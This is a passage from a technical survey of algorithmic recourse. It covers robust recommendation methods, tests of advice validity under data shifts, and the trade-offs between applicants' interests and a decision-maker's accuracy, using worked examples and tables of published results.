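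In the psychiatric example, both weights are 1, and a patient with a general score C of −1 reaches the boundary with an examination result E of 1. If each weight may change by up to 0.1, the worst case for this patient is a weight of 1.1 on C and 0.9 on E. The patient then needs −1.1 + 0.9E ≥ 0, so the advice is to raise E to about 1.22.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three real changes in data: a corrected version of a German credit dataset, small-business loans from later years, and students from a second Portuguese school. The table gives their results for logistic regression, with cost measured as the total change in the features.

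| New data | Cost of CE | CE still accepted | Cost of ROAR | ROAR still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected credit records | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Later business loans | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Second school | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |

The margin tripled the cost on the credit data. On the business loans, ROAR has a lower cost than CE only because the CE search used there missed lower-cost options. Another standard method found changes with an average cost of 1.50, but the new model accepted only 16% of them.

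ROAR's search can also miss the best solution. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari, 2024) gives an algorithm that provably finds the lowest-cost robust recommendation for logistic regression and similar models when each weight can change by a limited amount. In the paper's tests, this algorithm was 10 to 100 times faster than ROAR and often achieved higher validity at a lower cost. But the cost could still rise steeply as validity approached 100%, so part of it is inherent in requiring robustness.

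Recommended changes can be smaller if they only have to withstand fewer possible changes to the model. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) limits the total change in all the weights instead of the change in each one. In the psychiatric example, a total limit of 0.1 lowers the recommended examination result from 1.22 to 1.11. In one comparison on the business loans, the combined measure of loss and size of the recommended change was 0.53 with a separate limit for each weight and 0.32 with a total limit. The lower figure comes with less protection, because the total limit covers fewer model changes. The paper also states its optimality result for other ways of measuring the total, but its proof assumes that the worst change affects only one weight. That holds for the sum of absolute changes, which the experiments used, but not for Euclidean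 distance, where the worst change is spread over several weights.

*ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2025) defines the set of possible models differently. It looks for advice that works for all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. This is a sensible precaution against chance differences between training runs. But if many followers fake an effect variable, retraining can produce a model that ignores that variable, and this model may be much less accurate on the old data than the original. A set of nearly optimal models for the old data would then leave out the model that followers will face.

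### Tests on shifts that recourse did not cause

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often advice without a deliberate margin fails when the data change for reasons other than people following the advice. They trained one model, then a second on data from a later time or a different place, and checked whether the second accepted the profiles recommended for the first.

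For bail decisions, they compared records from 1978 and 1980. The second logistic regression rejected 97% to 98% of the recommended profiles, depending on the recourse method, even though both models were about 95% accurate. With gradient-boosted trees, less than 0.5% were rejected. In the comparison between students in Jordan and Kuwait, at least 30% of recommendations failed in every case where the method could produce any, but each country had fewer than 130 students. Causal recourse was also unreliable. On corrected credit data, none of its recommendations failed with logistic regression, but 96% failed with a random forest. These results vary too much to suggest a typical failure rate, but they show that high accuracy before and after an update is little indication of whether recommendations remain valid.

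Rawal and colleagues also derive a formula for linear models. Suppose that recommended profiles lie beyond the boundary at distances that follow an exponential distribution with rate ρ, so that the average distance is 1/ρ. If the boundary then moves by δ against the applicants, the fraction of recommendations that fail is

1 − e^(−ρδ).

This is 86% with an average distance of 0.1 and a movement of 0.2, and it falls to 63% if the average distance doubles. They prove more generally that advice is more likely to fail when it takes less effort to follow, but the proof assumes that model changes average out to zero. Followers who game the model cause changes that don't average out, because retraining lowers the score where those followers end up.

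Advice can also fail because the applicant's own circumstances change. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, keep the classifier fixed and let features such as income follow a trend. If someone's real income falls by one unit a year, a margin of three units keeps the advice valid for three years. They prove that for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually make the advice invalid. Asking for new advice when the old advice fails doesn't help much, because the new action also takes time and may no longer be enough when the applicant completes it.

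Their experiments used realistic datasets but simulated trends. On loan data, a causal method with a small margin worked for 92% of people at first, 54% after ten steps and 15% after fifty. A margin ten times as large did worse at first but better later, with 78%, 60% and 39%. Their own method forecasts how each person's features will develop and plans for that. It achieved 82%, 89% and 72%, though the last figure varied greatly between runs. On data about reoffending, the forecast underestimated the trend, and after fifty steps the method worked for 78% of people, compared with 87% for a simple small margin.

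Kayastha and colleagues use forecasts similarly, but they forecast the model. Their algorithm balances the burden of following its advice under a predicted future model against the burden under the worst possible one. Relying fully on the prediction works well if it is right but can be very burdensome if it is wrong. Citing König and colleagues, they suggest that a company could base the prediction on the effects of its own advice.

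This could be useful, because a company can use its old records to estimate the outcomes of people who follow its advice by changing only effect variables. But when the company predicts its next model, it has to account for how advice based on that prediction will change what people do. If it expects the next model not to use GitHub activity and therefore stops recommending commits, fewer people will fake them, and GitHub activity may remain informative. The company would need advice that still works after the model is retrained on the people who followed it.

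### Why a margin only delays some failures

A margin cannot save advice if the followers' success rate g at a profile stays below the threshold t. The retrained model rejects the profile once followers exceed the critical share s* = p(h − t) / [p(h − t) + q(t − g)], where h is the original score and p and q are the profile's frequencies among original applicants and followers. A margin raises h, but h is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Therefore

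s* ≤ p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + q(t − g)],

which is below 1 whenever g is below t and followers reach the profile. Suppose that 10% of the original applicants have a profile, that all followers move to it, and that only 20% of them are qualified. At t = 0.5, the critical share is at most 0.05/0.35 = 14%, even if every earlier applicant with the profile was qualified.

A bigger margin can even make the advice fail sooner, because very strong profiles are often rare. Suppose 10% of the original applicants have a profile with a score of 0.6, and 2% have one with a score of 0.9. The surplus p(h − t) is 0.010 at the first and 0.008 at the second. If all followers move to the same profile and 20% of them are qualified, the critical share is 3.2% at the first profile and 2.6% at the second. Fewer followers are therefore enough to invalidate the advice at the second profile, even though they had to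 change more to reach it.

Margins help most when the recommended changes improve the outcome, but by less than the old data suggest. At t = 0.5, followers who start at an average probability of 0.3 need all of the improvement their new profile suggests if they stop at the boundary, but only a third of it if they reach a score of 0.9. Here the margin raises both g and h, so it can prevent failure at every share.

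In the psychiatric example, raising the examination result to 1.22 instead of 1 increases the first patient's original score from 0.50 to 0.56. It does not change the true probability of a good outcome, which stays at 0.16 if the background factors are drawn afresh. ROAR could avoid this mistake if the company chose a Δ that allows the weight on E to fall to zero but leaves the weight on C alone. Then no examination result would be sufficient for a patient with C = −1, and the method would have to recommend a higher general score. But a company can choose Δ this way only if it knows which features are effects, and then it could simply recommend changing causes.

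### Models that use only causes

A company can also remove effect variables from the decision model. If the recourse method ignores them too, this removes both sources of failure in Theorem 5.2 of König and colleagues. An applicant's GitHub profile no longer affects whether they get advice or which advice they get, and there is no reason to recommend commits, because the model doesn't use them. Even counterfactual explanations are then performatively valid, as long as there are no unobserved confounders.

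Restricting the decision model to causes may not be enough, because individualised ICR uses effect variables to infer an applicant's background factors and could bring the dependence back. As König and colleagues point out, the people who generate the advice may also have no say over the model.

Ignoring effect variables can make the model less accurate, because they often contain information that the causes don't. König and colleagues warn of a large loss but don't measure it. It can be calculated for the psychiatric example, since two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. The correlation between the general score C and the outcome Y is 0.71, so a model that uses only C is right for 75% of patients. The correlation between C + E and Y is 0.87, so the original model is right for 83%. The loss is larger when the effect variable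 measures the outcome more precisely. If the examination had an error variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the best model with both features would be right for 93%.

The original model is more accurate at first, but the causes-only model is more accurate once people follow the advice. This assumes that the background factors persist and that every rejected patient reaches the boundary with the least effort. With the original model, rejected patients change their examination answers, and the model then accepts everyone. Five sixths of the patients it accepted at first have a good outcome, but only one sixth of those who followed the advice do, so its accuracy falls from 83% to 50%. With the causes-only model, rejected patients raise their general score to 0. Half of them then have a good outcome, compared with three quarters of the patients accepted at first, so accuracy falls from 75% to 62.5%.

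If everyone follows the advice, the model that was less accurate on the old data is therefore more accurate after recourse. But raising the general score is probably much harder than giving different answers, so fewer patients would do it. A company has less to gain from dropping the effect variables if it gives hardly any advice or if nobody can fake those variables.

Dropping effect variables can also hurt people whose strengths show only in those variables, such as the self-taught programmers. In lending, late payments on earlier loans may be more a sign of unreliability than a cause of it. A lender that ignored them would know much less about its applicants, and careful borrowers with low incomes could lose access to credit.

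### Promising to honour past advice

A company can keep its model and its advice, and guarantee approval to applicants who follow the advice. Rawal and colleagues, citing Wachter and colleagues, argue that a decision-maker must be able to approve any new application that fully carries out its recommendations. Otherwise, they argue, applicants are worse off and the decision-maker loses credibility. This guarantee can protect applicants from every kind of model change, including unpredictable ones, and the company doesn't need a causal model to offer it.

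The promise moves the loss from applicants to the company. Suppose that a lender gains $1,000 when a loan is repaid and loses $4,000 when the borrower defaults. It breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8, so t = 0.8. If it honours its advice to followers who repay only 60% of the time, the average result per loan is

0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $4,000 = −$1,000.

In general, each honoured recommendation costs the company (t − g) multiplied by the sum of the gain from a good outcome and the loss from a bad one. A lender might pass some of this on to other customers through higher interest rates. Borrowers who default also suffer, since they have debts they can't pay. If an employer hires an unqualified programmer, colleagues may have to correct the programmer's work.

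If g is at least t, the promise costs the company nothing on average, which makes it a useful test of the advice. A company that recommends effective training can afford to guarantee the result. If it recommends cosmetic changes instead, it will lose money on every group of followers whose success rate is below t, so it has a reason to find out which changes really help. Without the promise, applicants carry the risk, and they usually know far less than the company about the model and how earlier followers fared.

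If the company's promise covers only people who can show that they received the advice, it protects them, but the retrained model still rejects self-taught programmers with the same profile. The advice is therefore still performatively invalid, because the definition covers everyone with an accepted profile. If the company instead promises to accept anyone with the profile, it protects both groups, but people who never received advice can also copy the profile. An expiry date would limit the burden of either promise, but it has to leave people enough time to complete the recommended action.

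Instead of promising acceptance, a company could restrict how fast its model changes. Suppose that no score may fall by more than a fixed amount per update. A profile with an original score h then stays accepted for at least n updates if this amount is no more than

(h − t)/n.

A model retrained every quarter is updated eight times during a two-year degree, so n = 8. With h = 0.7 and t = 0.5, the score may fall by at most 0.025 per update. Advice that takes people only to the boundary gets no protection, because h − t is then zero, so the limit works best together with a margin. In the meantime, the company knowingly uses outdated scores and bears the same loss per follower as under a promise.

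*Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models with Recourse-Seeking Users* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests related ideas in a simulation with limited places. In each round, some rejected people improve their scores, the system labels the k highest scores as accepted, and the next model learns from those labels. People who follow a recommendation but still miss out are labelled as rejected despite their good features, which raises the standard. The paper proposes two remedies. Dynamic Continual Learning builds on continual learning, which helps a model learn from new data without forgetting what it learned before. Fair-top-k replaces the rule of accepting the k highest scores. Together, the two methods reduced the effort recourse requires by around 70%, while balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for accepted people and the accuracy for rejected people, stayed near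 90%.

But the labels in this simulation come from the previous model's ranking, so "accurate" here means consistent with that ranking. The simulation doesn't model outcomes such as loan repayment or job performance. The results suggest that a company can stop its standard from drifting upwards, but they don't show how much it would lose if the followers it accepted had not improved.

### What recourse does to accuracy

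Fokkema and colleagues examine the decision-maker's side of the problem. They define the risk of a classifier f as its expected loss, and compare the risk before and after people act:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X₀), Y)] and R_Q(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

X₀ is a person's original profile, and X is their profile after recourse. For people who don't act, X equals X₀. Y is the outcome, and its distribution can change when people act. In the main theorem, the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate. Recourse counts as harmful if it raises the risk.

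They assume what happens to Y and analyse two extremes, in which followers are either all compliant or all defiant. The theorem also assumes that the classifier is optimal, that people on its boundary have a 50% chance of a good outcome, and that the change that takes the least effort always moves a person exactly to the boundary. It doesn't require everyone to follow the advice.

The result follows from counting errors. Let b be the fraction of the population that follows the advice, and m the fraction of these followers who would have had a good outcome without acting. An optimal classifier rejected all of them, so m is at most one half. If they had stayed rejected, the classifier would have been wrong about a fraction m of them. Once it accepts them, it is wrong about everyone with a bad outcome. The error rate for the whole population therefore rises by

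b(1 − 2m) if followers are defiant, and b(½ − m) if they are compliant.

With b = 0.4 and m = 0.1, the increase is 16 percentage points in the compliant case and 32 in the defiant case. In an example with two overlapping normal distributions, where every rejected person follows the advice, the error rate rises from about 12% to 31% if they are compliant and to 50% if they are defiant.

Real classifiers aren't optimal, so Fokkema and colleagues prove a second version for classifiers whose boundary is only approximately right, meaning that people on it have a success rate within ε of one half. Compliant recourse still raises the error rate of such a classifier if at least a fraction ½ + ε of the followers would have had a bad outcome without acting. This holds for any reasonably accurate classifier, but recourse can lower the error rate of a poor one.

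The experiments show both effects. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, the error rate of logistic regression rose from 13% to 32%, and that of the largest neural network from 3% to 26%. On a dataset of two nested circles, which no straight line can separate, the error rate of logistic regression fell from 52% to 36%.

Fokkema and colleagues also used three real datasets, two about credit and one about income. These contain no outcomes for people who followed advice, so the researchers trained a separate classifier to estimate the success rate for each profile and drew the new outcomes from it. With the simplest recourse method, the error rate on the income data rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for gradient-boosted trees. Errors increased in most cases on this dataset and on one of the credit datasets. On the other credit dataset, only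 7% of people had a bad outcome, and the estimates were too variable to show whether errors increased.

All of these experiments assume that people follow the recommendations. They test what happens when people move towards an uncertain region, but do not measure how often real people who follow a recommendation improve.

### Where the interests of applicants and decision-makers conflict

Fokkema and colleagues conclude from these results that recourse is not reliably beneficial and that its current form needs rethinking. But a higher error rate does not always leave the company or the applicants worse off. Suppose 1,000 people follow their recommendations, 100 of whom would have been qualified without acting, and let t = 0.5. Suppose also that the company gains 1 from accepting a qualified person and loses 1 from accepting an unqualified person.

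| Situation | Qualified | Wrong decisions | Company's result | Model retrained on followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse, all rejected | 100 | 100 | 0 | |
| Accepted, nobody improved | 100 | 900 | −800 | rejects |
| Accepted, 50% qualified | 500 | 500 | 0 | accepts |
| Accepted, 70% qualified | 700 | 300 | +400 | accepts |
| Accepted, 95% qualified | 950 | 50 | +900 | accepts |

At a success rate of 50%, the company makes five times as many mistakes as without recourse, but it loses nothing, and 400 more people are qualified. At 70%, it still makes three times as many mistakes but is clearly better off. The number of mistakes falls only if the followers' success rate is above 1 − m, which is 90% here. A company that judges its model by accuracy may therefore stop giving advice that would benefit both the company and its applicants. ICR with a target of 95% avoids this problem but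 requires much more effort from applicants.

If the followers' success rate is below t, the most accurate decision is to reject the profile, but performative validity requires the company to keep accepting it. Better statistics can't resolve this conflict, because a more accurate model will reject these followers more reliably. The company has to take the loss from accepting them, reject them, or give different advice.

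A company that expects people to respond to its advice can also protect itself by shifting its decision boundary in advance. Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 50 and anyone can gain up to 10 points by memorising old questions. If the examiner raises the pass mark to 60, the same people pass as before, but those who would honestly have scored between 50 and 59 now have to memorise questions to do so. Fokkema and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever followers are defiant and the company can shift its boundary to cancel the effect of the advice. The company's lowest achievable error rate is then the same with and without recourse, and applicants do extra work without benefiting from it.

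If the extra 10 points reflect real learning, the examiner benefits, because the same people pass but some of them know more. Fokkema and colleagues describe a bank that lends to the same customers as before but makes some of them reduce their risk of default first. Its advice can be performatively valid, since those who follow it reach the success rate that the stricter rule requires. But performative validity only compares the retrained model with the one that gave the advice, so it doesn't protect applicants who would have been accepted if the bank had never offered recourse and kept its original standard.
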